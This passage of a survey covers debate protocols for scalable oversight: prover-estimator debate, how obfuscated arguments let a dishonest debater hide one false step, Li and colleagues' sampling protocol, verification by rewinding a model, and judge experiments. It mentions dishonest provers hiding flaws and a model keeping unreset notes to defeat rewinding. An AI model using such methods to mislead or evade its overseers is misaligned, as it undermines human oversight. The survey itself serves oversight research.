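The payoffs are zero-sum between the prover and the estimator. In a longer debate, the debaters split the chosen subclaim in the same way, and the stakes double each round, or more generally grow by a factor of ρ, until the judge decides the last subclaim. At the end, a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence the judge examines, so the prover cannot tailor it to the dispute.

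### A debate with numbers

Suppose the prover correctly claims that a drug works. Its three subclaims, all true, are that each of three trials showed a benefit, and its rule is that the drug works if most of the trials showed one. An honest estimator gives the claim and every subclaim a probability of 100%, and the prover earns only its opening 1/4 of a point.

Now suppose the estimator pretends that the claim is only 40% likely. It can go on to tell the truth about the trials, or it can try to make its story consistent. To do the latter, it says that there is a 40% chance that all three trials showed a benefit, and a 60% chance that only one did, with each trial equally likely to be the one. Each trial then has a 60% chance of having shown a benefit. The prover says "too low" each time, and on average earns the following:

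| Estimator's behaviour | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lies about the drug only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lies about the drug and the trials | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An estimator that lies loses 0.15 fewer points in the opening, but later loses more than it gained. It can postpone that loss by lying again, but the stakes rise and the judge decides the last round.

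The estimator can be safe without finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Suppose the right answer is no, but the prover says yes and offers 100 subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0%. It then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so every subclaim has a 99% chance of being true.

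The prover earns nothing in the opening. It also earns nothing from the consistency check, because the estimator's 0% implies that every combination it allows contains a false subclaim. In the last round, if the prover picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also earns zero on average. If the prover had said no at the start, it would have earned 0.25 points from this estimator.

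The estimator wins because it states exactly what it knows, which is that there is one flaw and it could be in any of the 100 subclaims. To express this, it has to give probabilities to combinations of subclaims. If it had treated the subclaims as independent, each with a 99% chance of being true, the probability that all 100 were true would have been about 37%. This would have contradicted its 0% for the main claim, and the prover could have earned about 0.18 points by pointing out the inconsistency.

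### Stability

An honest prover can have a sound argument and still earn almost nothing. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before, 0% for the conclusion and 99% for each subclaim. The prover earns nothing in the opening or the consistency check. In the last round, it earns only 0.01 points, because the estimator's probability for each subclaim is just one percentage point too low, even though its probability for the conclusion is completely wrong.

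Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments by requiring stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, an estimator that is wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε is wrong about the conclusion with probability at most ρ times ε, however the errors are correlated. The smallest such ρ equals the decomposition's fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the mathematics of yes-or-no functions.

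For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. An argument from many pieces of evidence does better. Suppose eight of 12 studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn it, the estimator has to claim that two of the eight are flawed. If it picks the two at random, it has a 1/4 chance of being wrong about each of the eight and is certain to be wrong about the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

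The prover could use a larger ρ, but this shrinks its reward for honesty. With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For the argument with 100 necessary steps and one level, that is one ten-thousandth of a point when ρ is 100, compared with a quarter of a point when ρ is 2. A smaller reward is harder to detect among the random gains and losses of training. With ten subclaims per claim and five levels, an opponent that picks subclaims at random would catch a single hidden flaw once in 100,000 debates, while prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 2 would need on the order of 32 debates to give a useful signal.

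Completeness requires stability. Without it, an honest prover may fail to earn its reward, so debate cannot confirm some true answers. Completeness also requires that the honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. Soundness does not depend on stability, because an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's earnings low even if the argument is unstable and nobody can answer its subclaims.

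A prover with an unstable argument might be able to repair it by offering several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and going with the majority. This follows John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each piece of evidence has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three pieces is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.9% of the time.

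The repair carries a safety risk. If all five pieces of evidence contain the same hidden mistake, their majority is still wrong 10% of the time, however many such pieces the prover adds. The protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish its independence another way. Brown-Cohen and Irving were unsure whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if their errors are related.

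Mathematical proofs clearly lack stability, because one false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on messier evidence. This would work if every important question could be divided into those two kinds of claim, which they call an optimistic hope. They also left open whether any protocol could do without stability. A protocol from October 2026 and its lower bound address that question.

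### What the theorems guarantee

In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator's uncertainty was exactly right. The general theorem covers cases where it is not. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The prover therefore can't identify whether the probabilities are too high or too low often enough to benefit.

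The proof constructs this estimator by repeated correction. It starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever the prover's strategy can detect a difference between these probabilities and the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove it. Each correction moves the probabilities measurably closer to the truth, so only a limited number are possible. The limit depends on the number of subclaims and the smallest difference that matters, but not on how hard the subclaims are to answer.

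Nobody can run this construction, because every correction requires the true answers. It proves that a fairly small program for the estimator exists, but doesn't show how to find it. Training would have to find a similar program from the rewards alone, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.

The program is also small only if each claim has few subclaims, because the estimator has to describe every combination of answers. With q subclaims, the bound on the program's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. With 100, the bound would be too large to be useful, although the estimator in the example needed only a simple rule because all the subclaims looked alike.

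The theorem limits the prover's average reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular question, because luck can help a dishonest prover or hurt an honest one in a single debate. If a prover answers 70% of questions correctly, a good estimator can hold its average reward to 70% of the honest reward plus a small allowance for error. A developer could therefore use the average reward to check whether training has worked. This check depends on the quality of the estimator, since a poorly trained one would let a dishonest prover score well.

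The equilibrium result depends on who moves first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. The prover leads because the estimator constructed in the proof depends on the prover's strategy. In training, this would mean updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

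In every such equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For an ε of 1%, this is more than 95%, but the conditions are demanding. With a ρ of 2 and five levels of subclaims, the argument may be unstable on at most one question in 6,400, and the prover may be unable to answer its subclaims on at most one in 6,400.

### Objections and replies

Brown-Cohen and Irving posted the protocol on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change in a later version, but the corrected version of July 2026 still has it.

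Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes why the result should not count for more, since obfuscated arguments now seemed to threaten only completeness. She answered that she had always considered them a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

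The RSA-2048 example supports her. The honest debater's proof that the number is composite is short, but every step must still be right. Under the new rules, a dishonest prover can no longer gain by hiding the factors among many ranges, but an honest prover may not gain much from its proof either. Unlike simply ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol provides a way to reward stable ones, and nobody has to decide beforehand which arguments are obfuscated.

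Barnes saw two ways obfuscated arguments might matter less. First, they may be rare in practice. Her recipe for building them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is structured, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a new protocol might detect when debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. Irving agreed with her assessment.

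Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked for a claim that has no stable argument. Barnes replied that an argument has to be stable and compact, and that improving one tends to worsen the other. She read the stability condition as excluding every argument in which errors can build up, including any proof. Under the corrected rules, the exclusion is a matter of degree because ρ can be larger than 1, but long chains of necessary steps still earn very little reward.

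Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Pfau proposed measuring this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

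The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover can identify the flaw and the estimator cannot. Irving answered that the protocol assumes the two are the same model or similar ones. If the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning or context, he thought the prover should not be able to hide things. He expected the guarantee to fail with a much stronger or very different prover. An estimator that assigned every subclaim a 99% probability would then lose almost a full point whenever the prover picked the false one and challenged its probability as too high.

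Charlie Steiner raised the possibility that human judges have a systematic bias, such as rating claims with negative wording as improbable. Suppose they accept that "90 of 100 patients survive" but doubt that "10 of 100 patients die". The prover can use one statement as the claim and the other as its subclaim. It can then benefit if the estimator gives both the same probability, which differs from the judge's for one of them, or if the estimator matches the judge and so gives inconsistent probabilities.

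Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He described debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation, in which people would examine every branch of the argument. The rules can at best make the shortcut agree with the full computation, so if biased judgments would make the full computation unsafe, debate is unsafe too. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

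## How far a conclusion may depend on any single step

Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest prover very little when one false step could overturn its argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether other rules could do better. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. They also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much less work.

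Li and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice first answers the main question. The debate then runs through a fixed number of levels, each with three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. A rule that everyone has accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to her answer for the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. Alice loses if the sensitivity exceeds a preset limit ρ.
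3. If she passes, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next level.

At the bottom level, the judge answers the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Under these rules, Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He does not need to find the false subclaim, so an obfuscated argument cannot defeat him by hiding it.

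### Hiding a lie among 99 papers

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice has carried out a research project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The judge would believe this if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported her claim. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports it.

Suppose Alice concludes that most of 99 papers support the assumption, and she claims that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of finding a lie. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single lie could be enough, and Bob's chance could fall to 1/50.

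Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining subclaims. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the conclusion. Suppose Alice picks a sensitive block at random and lies about every subclaim in it, and Bob then picks one subclaim. Alice chooses the probability of each block to make Bob's best chance of picking a lie as small as possible. The fractional block sensitivity is one divided by that chance.

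Bob can find the number by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns appear only in weighted sums. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. Then:

- maximise the sum of all the weights w_B,
- subject to the condition that, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity. Dividing each weight by the total gives the odds with which Alice should choose her blocks.

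This program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. It gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0. Then:

- minimise the sum of all the weights t_i,
- subject to the condition that, for each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it add up to at least 1.

Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives the probability that Bob picks that subclaim. When Alice claims 66 papers, the best solution gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights sum to at least 1. The total of all the weights is 66/17, or about 3.9.

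| Alice's argument | Fewest lies that could reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers in favour, majority needed | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 in favour, majority needed | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 99 of 99 in favour, all needed | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |
| 99 of 99 in favour, majority needed | 50 | 99/50, about 2.0 | at least 51% |

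The sensitivity depends on both the rule and Alice's answers. With a limit of 4 and a majority vote, she needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. If the conclusion requires all 99 papers and Alice argues that it is false because one paper is flawed, the sensitivity is 1, and Bob goes straight to that paper.

The two programs also settle any dispute over whether an argument exceeds the limit ρ. Weights on blocks that sum to more than ρ prove that the argument is too sensitive, and weights on subclaims that sum to at most ρ prove that it is not. The solution is easy to see for a majority vote, but it may be hard to compute for an irregular rule because the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

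### Three levels, and ten

The judge may also be unable to decide whether a paper is correct, so the debate usually needs several levels. The proof that Bob can still catch a lie goes through them from the top level down.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Then at least one of her answers to the subclaims is also wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Bob's weights for that block add up to at least 1, and his weights for all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. He therefore picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then defends a false answer at the next level. After d levels, the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

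With a limit of 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. An honest Alice with an acceptable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. Over 293 runs, the chance of catching a lie is at least 99%, and the judge answers 293 questions in total. If there are 99 subclaims at every level, checking the whole argument would require answering 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 questions.

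This limit does not help with a conjunctive argument. The steps of a long computation are all correct if both halves are correct, and the debaters can keep halving in the same way. A claim that needs two subclaims has a sensitivity of only 2, so it stays within a limit of 4 at every level. But the sensitivities multiply across levels. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps, and if only one is false, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it in each run. The judge would need 4,714 runs to be 99% sure of catching it, which is more work than checking every step.

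The ten-level argument in formal logic, with its one false leaf, has this shape. Alice also cannot get around the limit by regrouping her steps. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a conjunctive argument can have at most 64 steps.

### Why other rules cannot do much better

For the lower bound, Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker. The checker sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims, can exchange any number of messages with her, and can ask the human-judgment oracle m questions.

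The proof compares two worlds. In one, Alice's conclusion is true, and the checker has some probability of asking about each bottom-level subclaim. Alice's side of the linear program guarantees that there is a sensitive block the checker rarely asks about. In the other world, human judgment differs on exactly that block, which makes her conclusion false. The checker can tell the two worlds apart only by asking about a subclaim in the block. If every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the probability that it asks about one is at most m/ρ^d.

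To be right at least 99% of the time in both worlds, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that minimum is 63, while the protocol uses 293. The ratio stays roughly the same as the tree grows.

This lower bound applies to each individual tree, whereas lower bounds often show only that some difficult case exists. Li and colleagues therefore call their protocol instance-optimal, meaning that even on one particular problem, no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can need far fewer questions. The proof assumes that all the bottom-level questions are different, because if they were all the same, asking one would settle everything. The upper and lower bounds match only if all the steps are about equally sensitive, since the protocol's guarantee uses the highest sensitivity in the tree and the lower bound uses the lowest.

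The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question from the judge, but Bob has to work through the whole tree to choose it. If Bob already knew where the flaw was, he could also name it at once. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use what Bob knows, perhaps by exploiting Alice's computational limits.

### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

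The two protocols suit the same arguments, since stability amounts to low fractional block sensitivity, but their guarantees differ. Prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's reward only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds even in the worst case, so enough runs will almost certainly expose Alice whichever question she answers wrongly.

The estimator also has to adapt to the prover's strategy, whereas Bob's odds depend only on the subclaims and answers he sees. Li and colleagues therefore describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. They expect this to make training more stable but offer no experiment to support that.

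The description is accurate for Alice, who wins every run if she is honest and has an acceptable argument. It is only approximately accurate for Bob. If he knew where the lie was, he would do better in a single run by picking it than by sampling, but sampling works almost as well over enough runs.

### True claims that lose

Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and knows no other argument for the theorem. If the judge's limit on total sensitivity is 64, Alice loses. Raising the limit to 1,000 would allow her proof, but the judge would then need 4,603 runs to be 99% sure of catching a false step, which is more work than checking the whole proof.

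Li and colleagues consider it natural to restrict how far a conclusion may depend on any single step. They argue that fuzzy human judgments are likely to contain errors, so people should distrust an argument that fails if any one of those judgments is wrong. They have a point, because small doubts add up quickly when every step is necessary.

But the defence works only for fuzzy steps. If each of the 1,000 steps in the proof has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the whole proof has a 99.9% chance of being right. The protocol still rejects it because sensitivity measures how easily a liar could hide a false step, not how reliable an honest step is. The judge has good reason to reject a proof that nobody can check efficiently, even though the proof may still be strong evidence.

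A computer could check a mathematical proof in Lean, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed. Many practical arguments are harder to classify. Alice's research project probably contains conjunctive parts, since one wrong line in the code that cleans the data could ruin every later result. Whether that line does what the project needs may be a matter of judgment, which Lean cannot check. Alice also cannot always add independent evidence, because there may be only one version of the data.

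The loss is greatest where a critic could have found the flaw without sampling. Li and colleagues mention DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, in whose training one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A critic that can recognise a false step can point to it directly, even in a proof with very high sensitivity.

### What the guarantee assumes

The rule for combining subclaims has to be right. If a majority of the papers supports a false assumption, Alice can answer every subclaim truthfully and still win. She could also win with one-sided evidence, by choosing 99 favourable papers from a much larger literature. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct conclusion. Here, that includes checking that the list of papers is complete.

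Alice also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim in her argument, because even a harmless mistake can make her lose the debate. Suppose the judge can assess each paper directly, so that one level is enough. Sixteen runs then give a 99% chance of catching a false majority. But if Alice has honestly misjudged one of her 66 papers, she has a 22% chance of losing at least one of those runs, although 65 papers still support her. The judge could count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first, since she would lose 26% of runs with 17 wrong papers and 1.5% with one. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover this variation.

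The judge at the bottom level must make no mistakes either. The model defines the correct answer to a bottom-level question as whatever the human-judgment oracle says. If a real judge answered 1% of these questions wrongly at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. Repeating the disputed question many times, as in the 2023 protocol that Holland and colleagues analysed, helps with random errors but not with a shared bias.

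Low sensitivity gives some protection against bias. In the three-level example, to win every run with a false answer, Alice would need at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 bottom-level questions that the judge gets wrong in her favour, whereas in a conjunctive tree she would need only one. But a single bias could still affect thousands of similar questions.

Both the protocol and the lower bound treat human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could adapt the classical methods for checking a single prover to human judgment, because that would require something like reading the code behind it. Irving and Simon Marshall went further in a 2025 post, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*. They argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it holds for every black box.

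### Proofs with only one AI system

In this protocol, Bob only does a calculation and makes a random draw, so the judge could play his part too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states more generally that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, the debate reduces to an argument by a single prover with the same guarantees.

Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi had already studied single-prover methods in *How to Avoid Debate*. They were concerned that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Their main results apply to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share ε of the human answers changes. One of their protocols works as follows:

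1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
2. The prover shows that these recorded answers lead to the result it claims.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them against human judgment.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, and the chance that every check misses them is at most 14%. When ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the computation is. More checks would reduce that chance.

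Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which the checker gives every answer the same weight. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, a uniform check has a 17% chance (17/99) of finding a lie. Bob's chance is 26% because he ignores the 33 papers that Alice counts against herself. Chen's verifier needs a description of the whole computation beforehand, and the prover must carry all of it out, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol Alice can build her tree as she goes and answers only the subclaims along one path.

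In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier returns an AI model to a saved state instead of using the cryptographic fingerprint. After each return, the model has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its answer to them. Cross-examination uses an earlier copy of a debater for a similar purpose. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

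Guan and colleagues tested this method by replacing the human judge with an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computations called the classifier between 256 and 67 million times, and the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls to limit the chance of accepting a false result to 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. So few random checks can be that reliable only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result, which means these computations were extremely robust to individual errors. The verifier saved time only when the computation made more than about seven million calls.

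Chen and colleagues also handle conjunctive arguments by further assuming that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from limited powers of its inputs. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points, so even one false answer makes the prover's polynomial wrong almost everywhere. The verifier can detect this with a single query at a random point, even if the conclusion depends on every answer.

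That random point will usually not correspond to a real question. A computer can extend a database to such points, but nobody knows how to ask a person about them. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for broader classes of oracle that a simple model could learn, and testing which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also leave open how to verify a task when nobody can describe the computation that would solve it.

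## How judges fare in experiments with one-sided and contested cases

Most experiments with real judges measure what an opponent adds to a one-sided case, which is an easier test than facing an obfuscated argument.

### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with two debaters than under standard consultancy, where a single consultant could obscure the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, both human and AI, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness.

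In experiments of this kind, debaters can show the judge verified quotations, so an opponent can find and prove what a consultant left out. These experiments test one-sided evidence under the conditions that most favour the opponent, and do not test obfuscation.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Some of the earlier benefit apparently came from giving the judge text it was missing.

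Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding a text is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability. They gave weak AI judges three sets of expert-level questions, with stronger models as debaters. In standard debate, where each side had to keep its first answer, the judges were right 49.2% of the time. In the setting they analyse, the two models start with different answers and one of them is right, so random guessing would do about as well.

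Jiang and colleagues' alternative, in which the two models look together for the crux of their disagreement and either may adopt the other's answer, raised accuracy to 62.1%. This gain may have little to do with better judging, because they assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the models agree on. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which model gives way. They also assume that the models are broadly honest, whereas a debater rewarded for winning would have no reason to give way.

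### People judging facts they did not know

The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lacked expertise rather than access to a text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technical developments. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded some research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. In the debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 cites Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other copy replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

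Each judge picked a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of debate and then picked again. Each debater had at most 100 words per turn. Other judges went through standard consultancy instead. The five experiments included 507 people in total, of whom 92 judged a debate of this basic kind and 80 heard a single advocate:

| | Debate | Single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
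| Right afterwards | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence beforehand | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 68 | 73 |

The single advocate changed more minds than the debate did, but about as often for the worse as for the better, so people who heard only one side were no more accurate than before. Hearing one side also made them considerably more confident, and the debate raised confidence less.

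The debate group's 16-point improvement calls for some caution, because the group happened to start well below 50% accuracy and finished only nine points above the consultancy group. That nine-point gap has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The changes in individual answers are better evidence, since 19 of the 23 people who switched after a debate moved towards the correct answer.

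Debate also left many judges wrong. Of the 45 who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, nine chose the right specific statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards, which is a large improvement but still fewer than half.

Combining judges' verdicts helped somewhat. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate experiment, judges discussed the debate with one another, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

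The honest debater knew the decisive fact and could state it in one sentence, so none of this involved an obfuscated argument. But these judges had a harder job than those who could see verified quotations, because the researchers told them not to look anything up. They had to decide whether Concorde's history or a denial of it sounded more believable.

### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges did not generally improve on the same material. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A single advocate also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

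The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so these judges had less to learn than the human judges did.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, so that some judges would have an error to correct. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). But the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

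### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports more encouraging results for AI judges. A forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the same study and adds three comparisons in mathematics, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The authors work at or with Palaestra Research.

A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy of it, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and explains why. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, just over 700 competition-level mathematics problems, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

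The score is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of solutions deserving that label that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It penalises judges who approve everything. In the Opus pairing below, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378. Numbers in the model names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

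| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Debate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
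| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the defence led judges to agree with wrong solutions. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy in mathematics by 0.064, but the judge did just as well when nobody argued, so the gap doesn't show that debate helped the judge.

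The large gains are in code for the bigger Qwen pairing and in logic for both pairings. They come mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions, because the critic can point to a test input on which a program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. The Qwen gain in code falls from 14 points to about seven when the judge gets simpler instructions.

#### The capability threshold

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a "capabilities threshold". They give no figure for this threshold, which varies by task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that the judge's raw ability does not predict where debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, yet it gained a great deal from the critic.

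The threshold can be understood as two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. In code, both conditions failed for gpt-oss and for the smaller Qwen pairing. Their critics were about as good as the judges, so there was little to gain. A critic can also make a weak judge less careful. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% once a critic had spoken.

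Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The problems critics get wrong are harder, which probably explains part of the drop. The critic and judge also came from the same model family and may share blind spots. Still, the post describes much of the judging as probably "rubber stamping".

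Later rebuttals made almost no difference in the pairings where debate helped. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Evidently, a critic that had found a flaw could show it in one message, so these debates never needed to follow a disagreement through many levels.

A commenter on the post objected that this is a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. The authors agreed that it is not adversarial. Nobody in the study had to defend an answer they believed was wrong, so the study tested whether criticism exposes honest mistakes.

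*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* says that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to its protocol, because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. But the theory is built on many rounds of recursion. A better reason is that no proposer was trying to hide a flaw. The closest cases in the data are the critic's own errors, most of which were approvals of wrong solutions. In those cases the critic missed a flaw and the judge usually had no help finding it. But the critic believed the solution was right, whereas the opponent of an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false.

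### Persuasion by volume

A consultant can also overwhelm a judge with more claims than the judge can weigh. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and nobody argued the other side.

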